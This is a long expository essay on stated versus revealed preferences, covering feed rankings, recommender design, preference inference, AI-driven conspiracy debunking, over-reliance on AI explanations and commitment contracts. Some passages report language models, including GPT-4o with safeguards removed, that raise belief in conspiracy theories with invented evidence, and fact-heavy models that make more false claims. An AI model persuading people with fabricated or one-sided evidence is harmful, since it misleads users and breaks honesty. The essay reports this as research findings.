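*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a later study of the same site, since renamed X. It compared the general values of 715 American users in autumn 2024, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that a language model identified in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the ranking promoted. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

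The main reason may be how the ranking treats replies, rather than temptation. People's likes and reposts mostly fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could get up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on personal engagement come from only 149 people. If it is right, though, a ranking can get people's preferences wrong even when they act deliberately.

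### Ranking by what people say

If engagement is a poor guide, a feed could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry than Twitter's. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, and it contained about as much hostility towards that side as Twitter's did. A real platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, and might find civil ones from political opponents that people would be happy to read.

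In an earlier experiment, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues gave people actual recommendations. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train two systems, one for each kind of preference. They then randomly assigned 6,488 new people to get a single article, chosen either by one of the systems or at random. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems disagreed.

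| | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Felt better off after reading, out of 7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Felt their time was well spent, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

People also said they would pay slightly more for the service that recommended what they ideally wanted. But the payment was hypothetical, and everyone had to read the article whether or not they had chosen it. Outside an experiment, the 60% who don't open an improving article would get no benefit from it.

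Later attempts to build whole feeds this way have had mixed results. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports on feeds based on an interview about what each person wanted. People preferred these feeds to the baseline 40% of the time and preferred the baseline 38% of the time. People felt strongly in both directions, so the interviews did pick up something personal, but they didn't reliably produce a better feed.

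In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 young adults assemble a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants found their feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the news sources in them were more reliable. The researchers had selected people whose engagement conflicted with what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how common the conflict is.

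Large platforms already survey their users, but what they learn depends on the question. Facebook asks people how well a short video matches their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that users agreed only 48% of the time when Meta's earlier methods classed a video as a match. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63%. In a test with over 10 million users, adding the model's scores to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

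This fixes a real error by separating videos people care about from ones that merely caught their eye. But the bedtime user could truthfully say at one in the morning that a video matched their interests perfectly.

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, recommends asking users how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw, because their answers predict whether they come back the next day. The question makes sense in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But people often open apps out of habit, as users of one sec did, and a tempted user who expects to be back tomorrow night would answer "very likely".

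Bakhshi and colleagues also asked other users whether a video had been worth their time. That question is closer to what the bedtime user cares about, though the same video can be worth ten minutes at noon and not at midnight.

### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

A program could consider several reasons for what users do instead of asking them. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built the doughnut-shop program described earlier, which allows for temptation. It starts with possible agents that differ in what they like, what they believe (for example, about whether a restaurant is open) and how strongly they discount delayed rewards. It predicts how each would act and gives more weight to those whose predicted actions match the observed ones.

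Some of these agents value a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth. Suppose k is 1, and an agent is five steps from a café worth 10 and three steps from a doughnut shop worth 6. The café seems worth 1.7 and the doughnuts 1.5, so the agent sets out for the café. If the route passes the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth their full 6 at the door, while the café, two steps further on, seems worth only 3.3. A naive agent goes in, and a sophisticated one would have taken another street. An agent that simply preferred doughnuts would have headed for the shop from the start, so the route contains information that the final choice doesn't.

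But the program can detect only the biases that its designers included. For example, poor foresight produces the same discounting pattern as temptation in Gabaix and Laibson's theory, so a program designed without poor foresight as an option would misclassify it as temptation.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a set of goals and a "planner", the process that turns goals into actions. Observers see only the actions, and many combinations of goals and planner produce exactly the same ones. Take someone who watches videos every night:

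- They want videos and are perfectly good at getting what they want.
- They want sleep and are perfectly bad at getting what they want.
- They want nothing in particular and watch out of reflex.

All three descriptions will fit every future night too, so watching longer doesn't help. Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this also fails, because absurd explanations like these are about as simple as any that fit. The true explanation is probably more complicated, since real people have many specific biases that take a long time to describe.

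An observer therefore needs assumptions about how people go wrong. Evans and colleagues gave their program a short list of plausible biases, which leaves out anyone who is perfectly bad at getting what they want. This is reasonable, and people make similar assumptions about one another all the time, but it means the program's conclusion that someone was tempted depends partly on what its designers already believed about people.

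### Evidence that breaks the tie

Under some ordinary assumptions, a few extra observations can distinguish between the explanations that matter for the bedtime user. The table compares three people who all stay up on 73% of nights.

| | Tempted | Lacks information | Prefers the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses for Thursday at midnight | Sleep | Video | Video |
| After a clear new explanation | Lapses as before | Lapses less | Watches as before |
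| Regrets the late night | Yes | Once they learn what it cost them | No |

No single row is enough. For example, someone may feel regret because they gave in to temptation or because they have just found out why they are tired.

Even so, the evidence can add up quickly. Suppose an assistant thinks the three explanations equally likely and assumes, to use invented figures, that a tempted user would accept an offered lock 80% of the time, a user who lacks information 40%, and one who prefers the videos 30%. One acceptance raises the probability of temptation from 33% to 53%, and three independent acceptances raise it to 85%. More late nights alone would leave it at 33%, because all three users have them equally often.

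A film service could use ratings in a similar way. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every film a lasting value and an immediate pull. People weigh both when they choose a film and again when they rate it, but the paper assumes that ratings give more weight to lasting value. Suppose that value counts for 30% of a choice and 80% of a rating:

| | Value | Pull | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
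|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Reality show | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The viewer picks the reality show but would rate the documentary higher. The service can use both choices and ratings to infer how much the viewer values each program and how strongly it tempts them. If people's ratings always matched their choices, the ratings would add no information.

Recommending only documentaries wouldn't help much, because the viewer might leave for a worse show elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues' method therefore recommends the film that should lead to the most value, given the viewer's other options. For a student avoiding exam revision, this can mean recommending something dull or nothing at all. The method did better than the methods it was compared with in simulations and on a dataset of film ratings, but the researchers didn't try it on a live service.

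### Explaining behaviour by limited attention or memory

Other methods model a limit on what people can process rather than a temptation. In their study of YouTube comments, Hoiles and colleagues treated each group of about 3,500 viewers as a single decision maker who can't see exactly how popular a video is and must spend effort to find out. They tested whether any set of preferences satisfies two conditions. The group's commenting must have been the best available response on average, given what it noticed, and noticing more must not have been worth the extra effort.

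This method can fail, and did for a minority of groups, whereas the bedtime assistant could fit any lapse rate up to 80%. The method suits the decision it studies because viewers judge videos from a thumbnail, a title and a rough idea of their popularity. One finding was that people prefer to comment on videos they think are popular.

However, the method would give wrong results for a viewer who gives in to temptation. Someone might get drawn into arguments under political videos every night and regret it every morning. The data doesn't include that regret, and the method can only infer that they like such arguments or didn't look closely enough at the video. Treating thousands of people as one decision maker also hides any difference between what a viewer does at noon and at midnight.

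Zhu and colleagues' memory model, which they tested in a simulated maze, tracks one user at a time. It keeps a set of guesses about how fast the user forgets, and for each guess it simulates what the user might now remember. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. A memory can also change after the event, so a user who remembered an object's location correctly a minute ago may now be sure of the wrong one.

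Attributing lapses to forgetting works well for somebody who checks three rooms for their phone. But if a user plans an early night at noon and is still watching at midnight, a program that does this would have to conclude that they had forgotten the plan or the alarm. The more often they lapsed, the worse their memory would seem. Asking the user what time the alarm is set for would expose the mistake, but the program infers memory only from actions.

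### The case for trusting choices

Economists have good reasons to trust what people do over what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may predict behaviour badly, and that people may give the answer they think a researcher wants. It's easy for a user to tell an assistant at noon that they want to be asleep by eleven. They may be repeating what a doctor or partner has told them, or may like the idea of being someone who goes to bed early. If so, the late nights aren't lapses from a real goal, and an assistant that enforces the bedtime is imposing other people's opinions on the user.

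Kim and colleagues had participants build feeds for an imaginary person, hoping to get less flattering answers. This may make the answers more honest, but what people think a stranger should read isn't necessarily what they want to read themselves.

Enjoyment matters too. People in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues got more enjoyment from the articles they "actually" wanted than from the ones meant to improve them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that only the reflective self's preferences are the person's own, and no data could confirm that assumption.

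One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* once ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour film "Lawrence of Arabia" and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. A defender of revealed preference would say the researcher never much wanted to see the film, and that on the plane it only had to be better than the alternatives. Anwar and colleagues would say the researcher did want to see it, but something easier was always available at home.

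This objection applies much more to statements that require no sacrifice than to choices made in advance, which can require one. When participants in the phone experiment gave up money to keep their limits, they revealed a preference in the ordinary economic sense, and it conflicted with the one they revealed by scrolling. An economist who trusts only behaviour still has to explain both preferences.

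A feed could collect such choices without asking users about their ideals. It could let them decide in the afternoon what it should show after 11 p.m., and make any change take effect the next day, as Phone Dashboard did. Users who said they wanted early nights only because it sounded responsible could leave the setting alone. Naive users would probably leave it alone too, so the platform shouldn't take an unused setting as proof that they want the videos.

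## Where explanation works: conspiracy beliefs and checkable AI advice

Psychologists may have misjudged why people hold on to conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Believers rarely gave up these theories when corrected. A popular explanation was that they wanted to believe, because the theory gave them a sense of control or certainty, or made them feel special. If that were right, facts would be almost useless. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested a simpler possibility, that believers had never heard a good answer to their own particular reasons.

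### Eight minutes with a chatbot

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, whose prompt included their reasons and rating and instructions to change their minds. A control group talked to it about something else, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long.

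In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19% among those who discussed their theory and by 3% in the control group. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and their belief had not risen again. Still, only 27% of those who had discussed their theory were below the midpoint of the scale afterward, so most still thought it at least as likely to be true as false.

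A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and their belief did not fall significantly. That group was tiny, but the result suggests that people weren't just agreeing with whatever the chatbot told them.

These figures come from the original manuscript, which contained errors. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 they posted corrected files in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%. In Retraction Watch's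 *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

### Which part of the conversation matters

*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied the conversation in eight ways to find out why it worked. Belief still fell when the model stated that its goal was to change people's minds, when participants treated the conversation as a debate, when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its answers short. The conversation failed only when the model had to persuade people without counterevidence.

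This supports the information-flooding assistant's use of facts, but not its longer and longer messages. The messenger doesn't seem to matter much either, since in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

It seems to matter that the facts address the person's own reasons for a belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. People who discussed their theory with a model ended up believing it 0.38 standard deviations less than people who had read a fact sheet about the attack or discussed something else. The writer of a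 fact sheet has to guess which of these theories the reader holds, and why. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories as they emerge, before people become deeply attached to them.

Even beliefs tied to party politics weakened somewhat. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A conversation with the model about their specific claim reduced their confidence more than a statement that the claim was wrong did. Tailoring the conversation to people's values worked about as well as tailoring it to the information they lacked. But the model checked people's claims in both versions, so this doesn't show that an appeal to values would work alone.

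Motives may still play some part. In the original experiments, people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview lowered their belief by only about 6 points more than the control group, compared with 12 to 17 points for participants overall. Participants had also signed up for a paid survey, where a chatbot showed them the evidence. A believer who wants to protect a theory can usually avoid such conversations, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubt that many committed believers would seek one out. Motives could therefore have more effect on whether people look at evidence than on what they conclude from it.

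This is still a reason not to blame motives whenever a correction fails. These beliefs had persisted through years of general debunking, yet many weakened within minutes when someone addressed the believer's actual reasons. An assistant that attributed every persistent error to temptation or self-image would give up on people it could have helped.

### More facts, fewer of them true

An even larger set of experiments seems at first to support information flooding. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 language models could change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers assigned each model a side to argue and one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to moral values.

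The most persuasive strategy was to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model could use any approach. Some methods from political psychology did worse than that 8.3-point baseline. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the message to the person never added more than a point.

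But models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. The table shows the results for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were inaccurate.

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Checkable claims per conversation | Share rated accurate | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use facts and evidence | just over 25 | 62% | about 10 |
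| Use another strategy | under 10 | 78% | about 2 |

Someone who talked to the fact-heavy version heard about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. The errors don't seem to explain why it was persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts on one side of an argument may run out of good ones. The bedtime assistant has sent only true messages so far, but an assistant that kept adding new statistics could have the same problem.

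The effect also faded, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remaining a month later. Participants could stop after two exchanges and averaged seven, but they were in a paid study about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose such demanding conversations in ordinary life.

### A changed mind is not proof of help

Hackenburg and colleagues picked the side each model argued for, so the shift in opinion can't show that anyone ended up better informed. To test whether true arguments are more persuasive, researchers need to have the same model argue both sides. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against that theory. A fact-checking model judged about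 nine in ten of the theories false.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after ordinary GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

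People rated the misleading conversations more highly. With the unrestricted model, those who heard arguments for the theory rated the arguments' strength at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 among those who heard arguments against it. The first group also reported learning more new information, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. A company that judged its chatbot by how much it changed people's minds, or by how informative they found it, could conclude that the misleading version was at least as good.

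Instructing the model to stick to the truth helped a lot, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. But GPT-4o still raised belief in them a little under that instruction, even though the fact-checking model classed only 6% of its claims as clearly false. Accurate facts can mislead when someone selects only those that support one side. To learn whether an explanation helped, a company would have to check whether the user's new belief is true, which neither measure shows.

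### Explanations that make people trust wrong answers

People sometimes accept an AI system's wrong suggestion, even when they would have got the answer right alone. Researchers call this over-reliance. Designers hoped explanations would reduce it, because a person who sees bad reasoning should reject the answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three tasks and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, correct or not.

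Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom examine each explanation but form a general impression of the system's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation improves this impression. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong.

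Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, gave people the same explanation but more reason to think about it, and they reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, so they did less for those who probably needed them more. Similarly, people preferred screen-time trackers to blocking tools. But there may be a good reason to dislike cognitive forcing, because in a later maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, it also made people follow correct suggestions less often.

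### When checking is easier than trusting

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice. People can accept an AI's answer with almost no effort or work to check it, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, the form of the explanation made a big difference:

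| What people saw besides the suggested exit | Over-reliance in the hardest mazes |
|---|---|
| The path in words, such as "left, up, right" | About the same as with no explanation |
| The path drawn on the maze | Lower |
| The path drawn on the maze, turning blue after it crossed a wall | None |

The last group had only 15 people, so "none" is a rough result. In small and medium mazes, drawing the path made no clear difference. People could easily solve a small maze themselves, so an explanation saved them little work.

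People also relied on wrong suggestions less when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and checking always reveals the right exit, checking is worth a fifth of the reward, which is 10 cents for the larger reward and 0.2 cents for the smaller. Someone who finds checking as unpleasant as losing five cents should check only for the larger reward.

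Rational inattention predicts this, and here the bedtime assistant's theory of its user would be roughly right. Its usual response, sending more text, would still be wrong. The written directions contained the same path as the drawing, but people had to trace each step themselves, and more text would add to the effort that was keeping them from checking. Mazes also make errors unusually easy to show, because a wrong path visibly crosses a wall, while a mistaken diagnosis or a bad investment tip has no such visible sign.

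A pleasant conversation may make people check even less. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to verify the answers may restore some of their scepticism.

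### Accurate advice that stops people checking

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that even correct and effortless advice can lead rationally inattentive people to worse decisions. In one of their examples, scaled here to 100 patients, a treatment greatly helps 10 (a gain of 3 each), slightly helps 30 (a gain of 1 each) and harms 60 (a loss of 3 each). With λ at 1, a doctor without AI investigates every patient to some extent and treats most of the first group, nearly half of the second and almost none of the third, for a total gain of about 36.

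Now suppose an AI system identifies the first 10 patients without error. The doctor treats all of them and gains 30. Among the other 90, harm is twice as common as a small benefit, and investigating them is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor stops looking and treats none of them. The correct advice has reduced the total from 36 to 30. The patients are worse off, although the doctor is still better off once the saved effort is counted.

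Chen, Lin and Huang show that this can't happen when there are only two possible situations, as with a merely inattentive bedtime user. With more possibilities, advice that is easier to interpret can also lead to worse decisions. Easy checking helped in the mazes because it revealed the AI's errors, but in this example the advice removed the doctor's reason to check anything else.

### A rule and some awkward cases

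The conspiracy conversations and the mazes suggest that explanation works when someone lacks a specific fact or a way to check one, and has no competing desire at that moment. The believers hadn't heard an answer to their own reasons for believing. The maze solvers wanted the right exit and gained nothing from a wrong one.

The rule fits the success of Liebman and Luttmer's pension brochure and the weak response of employees who learned about their unclaimed match but still had to do the paperwork. Other cases show it is too strict. Savings reminders raised saving without telling people anything new about their own goals, so a fact can help someone who has merely forgotten it. Better foresight seems to make people more patient while the tempting option is still available, so an explanation can sometimes outweigh a competing desire that isn't too strong.

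The written maze directions pose the opposite problem. People wanted the right answer, had no way to check it and received an explanation, but the explanation didn't help. So the rule must also require that the explanation is easy to use. Calling laziness a competing desire wouldn't fix the original rule, because if we infer a desire whenever an explanation fails, the rule can never be wrong and an assistant can't use it to predict anything. The assistant needs separate evidence of the desire, such as a user choosing sleep for Thursday but the video for tonight.

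### Changing a belief and changing a habit

The conspiracy experiments measured beliefs and intentions, not behavior. After the conversation, participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but not significantly, perhaps because few had planned to protest.

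A changed belief can also last without further effort, because someone who has seen why a piece of evidence is wrong doesn't have to keep resisting it. The bedtime user, however, has to resist the videos every evening, and a correct belief about sleep is only one influence on that choice.

Suppose the user had thought a good night's sleep was worth 8 instead of 10. With β at 0.5, sleep would seem worth 4 at eleven at night, while the videos would still be worth 6. With the same random variation as before, the user would lapse on 88% of nights. One good explanation corrects the estimate to 10, and lapses fall to 73%. The user gains about one early night a week, so the assistant was right to explain. But the user's belief is now accurate, so another explanation would not correct anything.

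## Exercise contracts and what people endorse on reflection

Even after the assistant has explained everything it can, the bedtime user still needs an evening that makes sleep easier to choose, for example with the lock they could set at noon. Even if it works, people may not want this kind of help. Exercise is a good place to find out whether they do, because gyms sell several kinds of contract and record who turns up.

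### Paying for visits that never happen

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier matched the contracts of 7,752 members of three American health clubs with their attendance over three years. At two of the clubs, people could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or pay a standard monthly fee of up to $85, which saves money for anyone who goes more than eight or nine times a month. Members who paid over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $17. Four in five monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss over a membership was about $600.

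Members expected to go to the gym 9.5 times a month but went 4.17 times. At 9.5 visits, even the $85 contract costs less than $9 a visit, so it suited the attendance they expected. Someone who foresaw their own laziness might also choose the flat fee deliberately, because once they had paid, staying at home would no longer save them money, but these members overestimated how often they would go. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is overconfidence, either about self-control or about how efficiently people will organise their time, though persuasive sales staff could account for most of the findings.

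Members were also slow to cancel. The monthly contract renewed automatically until they cancelled, and on average 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract. People who paid extra for the option to cancel each month were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a year at the start.

A member who learned that they would probably go four times a month could have saved money by buying the pass, but they wouldn't necessarily have exercised more.

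### Putting one's own money at risk

Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, tested a contract designed to change exercise behavior itself. Their experiment involved 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company. They first offered some employees $10 per visit to the company gym, for up to three visits a week. The share who went in a given week roughly doubled from about 20%.

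The payments stopped after four weeks. About half of the paid group then received an email encouraging them to go no more than 14 days between visits for the next eight weeks. The others received nearly the same email, plus an offer to put up their own money, which would go to charity if they missed that goal. This allows an unusually direct comparison between a message alone and a message with an offer of commitment.

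Only 12% of the people who got the offer accepted it. They staked $58 on average, and 63% kept the pledge. In the following two months, weekly attendance was 9 percentage points higher than the control group's among everyone who got the offer, and 3 points higher among those who got the plain email. If the contracts caused the 6-point difference, each one raised its owner's chance of going in a given week by about 50 points, since only 12% of people had one. That is large but believable, because someone who would otherwise never go has to visit once a fortnight, or in half of all weeks, to keep the pledge.

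For the rest of the year, attendance in the group with the offer stayed about 25% above the control group's, while attendance in the group with the plain email was not statistically different from the control group's. In the journal version, Royer and colleagues report effects detectable several years later. People may have needed more than a month to form a habit, or the contract may have given them the idea of making similar bargains with themselves.

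Some of the people who signed exercise contracts did not seem to need them. Employees who already often went to the gym were at least as likely to sign as others, although they were already doing much more than the pledge required. According to the American Economic Association's *When do financial incentives lead to healthy habits?* (2016), very few of the members who paid for the gym but rarely went accepted the offer. Among employees who exercised less than they wanted to, those who were optimistic about reaching their target were more likely to sign. They were probably too optimistic, because nobody with similar expectations in the control group reached their target over the next month.

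Royer and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, and some involve only 155 people. The frequent gym-goers may have used the contract to save willpower, so they no longer had to argue with themselves about going. They may also have liked promising something they were sure to do.

### Contracts to exercise less

A later experiment by Carrera and co-authors (2022), *Who Chooses Commitment?*, casts more doubt on what signing an exercise contract shows. The researchers offered gym members contracts to exercise more and also contracts to exercise less. About half of the people who accepted a contract for more exercise also accepted one for less. A person might sensibly want one or the other but hardly both, so some people must have misjudged the offers, answered carelessly or wanted to please the researchers. Demand for the contracts also fell when the researchers made people more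 aware of their self-control problems, whereas the simplest theory of commitment predicts that it would rise.

The contracts for more exercise still increased exercise. But the experiment weakens the inference that someone who accepts a commitment is tempted and knows it. The bedtime assistant would need that inference if it used the lock as a test.

In the earlier calculation about the lock, three independent acceptances raised the probability of temptation from 33% to 85%. Suppose instead that a fifth of users accept anything the assistant offers, whatever the reason for their late nights. One acceptance then raises the probability to only 47%, and three raise it to 56%, because users who always accept are as likely to accept three offers as one.

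The assistant could identify users who say yes to everything by also offering something that nobody with their stated goal should want, such as a reminder at eleven to start a film. If only those users would accept it, a refusal puts the probability after three acceptances back at 85%. But trick questions are irritating, and it may be better to see whether the user still wants the lock after a few weeks, the way many of the phone users still wanted their limits.

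### Commitments that people break

Even someone who really wants a commitment can choose a bad one. John studied this with a bank in the Philippines, where she drew up savings plans for 913 low-income people and offered a random half an account that required regular deposits. Customers set their own goal, timetable and penalty. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty, which went to charity.

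By the date they had set for their goal, people who had been offered the account, including those who declined it, had saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, which had saved only 27. But only 27% of those offered the account opened it, and 55% of those who did defaulted, losing between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after opening, so most of these customers had saved very little to offset the loss.

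Most customers either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Bad luck could explain some defaults, but illness or a lost job would have made customers stop at any point in the plan. John suggests that many customers had chosen penalties too small to overcome their temptation to spend. Customers who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

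The bedtime example shows how a small misjudgement can have this effect, if we ignore the user's passing moods. Suppose the user promises at noon to pay a fine the next morning whenever they watch late. With a β of 0.5, watching is worth 6 minus half the fine at eleven, and sleep is worth 5, so only a fine above 2 will work. A user who thinks their β is 0.55 expects sleep to be worth 5.5 at eleven and calculates that any fine above 0.91 is enough. They set the fine at only 1, in case something unexpected keeps them up. At eleven, watching is still worth 5.5 and sleep only 5, so they watch, lose the sleep and pay the fine.

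If they had known their β exactly, they would have chosen a fine above 2 or decided that the risk was too great. If they had thought it was above 0.6, they would have expected no trouble and would not have signed a contract. The contract hurts someone who knows there is a problem but underestimates it.

Broken commitments are common in other areas too. John compares the results of many experiments, some of which appear here:

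| Commitment | Accepted it | Of those, followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the gym at least every 14 days or lose a stake | 12% | 63% |
| Quit smoking or lose one's savings | 11% | 34% |
| Pay in advance for check-ups for high blood pressure, and attend at least one | about 14% | 34% |
| Deposit a tax refund in a restricted account | 37% | 43% |
| Make regular deposits or pay a self-chosen penalty | 27% | 45% |

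People can benefit from trying even when they miss the target. A smoker who fails the test after six months may have smoked less in the meantime. But these contracts charge people extra for failing, and in four of the five rows most people failed. A lock that removes the videos avoids this problem because users can't break it, so they never pay a fine on top of losing sleep.

### The commitment puzzle

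Few people buy commitment devices outside experiments. Besides website blockers, the exceptions in Laibson's *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) include an alarm clock that jumps off the nightstand and the habit of deleting apps. Laibson says that deleting a chess game has saved him thousands of hours.

Yet the same people join organisations that restrict them. Universities impose deadlines, pop quizzes and laptop bans, and employers require attendance and frequent progress reports. Laibson calls this the commitment puzzle: private institutions do a lot to make people overcome their self-control problems, but they rarely advertise it, and few people seem to ask for it.

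His solution depends on how people choose where to work. Suppose effort e causes ½e² of discomfort today and brings a reward of e tomorrow. A worker planning ahead wants to choose e = 1. When the day comes, the reward counts for only β times as much, so the worker chooses e = β. With a β of 0.5, they do half as much as planned. Valued without present bias, that effort is worth 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 a day, compared with 0.5 for keeping to the plan.

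Suppose one firm is relaxed and another uses deadlines to get full effort from everyone. A naive applicant expects to work hard at either firm and sees no advantage in the deadlines. But if the applicant ignores that forecast and looks at how people at the two firms have done, the strict firm comes out a third better. Laibson calls this model-free forecasting, because the applicant needs no theory of their own behaviour. It explains why strict firms can attract workers and why they don't mention their strictness in job advertisements.

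The historian Clark, whom Laibson quotes, went further and argued that workers in the Industrial Revolution "effectively hired the capitalists to discipline and coerce them". This description is generous to factories, because employers profit from hard work and many workers had little choice about where to earn a living. Their presence therefore doesn't show that they endorsed the discipline. Students have more choice, but they also want the degree, so their attendance isn't clear evidence of endorsement either.

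Laibson's theory offers less hope for enforcing bedtimes. In his model, these forcing mechanisms arise in formal workplaces and don't operate at home, where the user has no employer to answer to. An assistant could supply the missing structure, but naive users wouldn't think they need it. A different kind of information might persuade them, such as evidence, if it existed, that people who tried the lock slept 40 minutes longer.

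### What people would pay to be told

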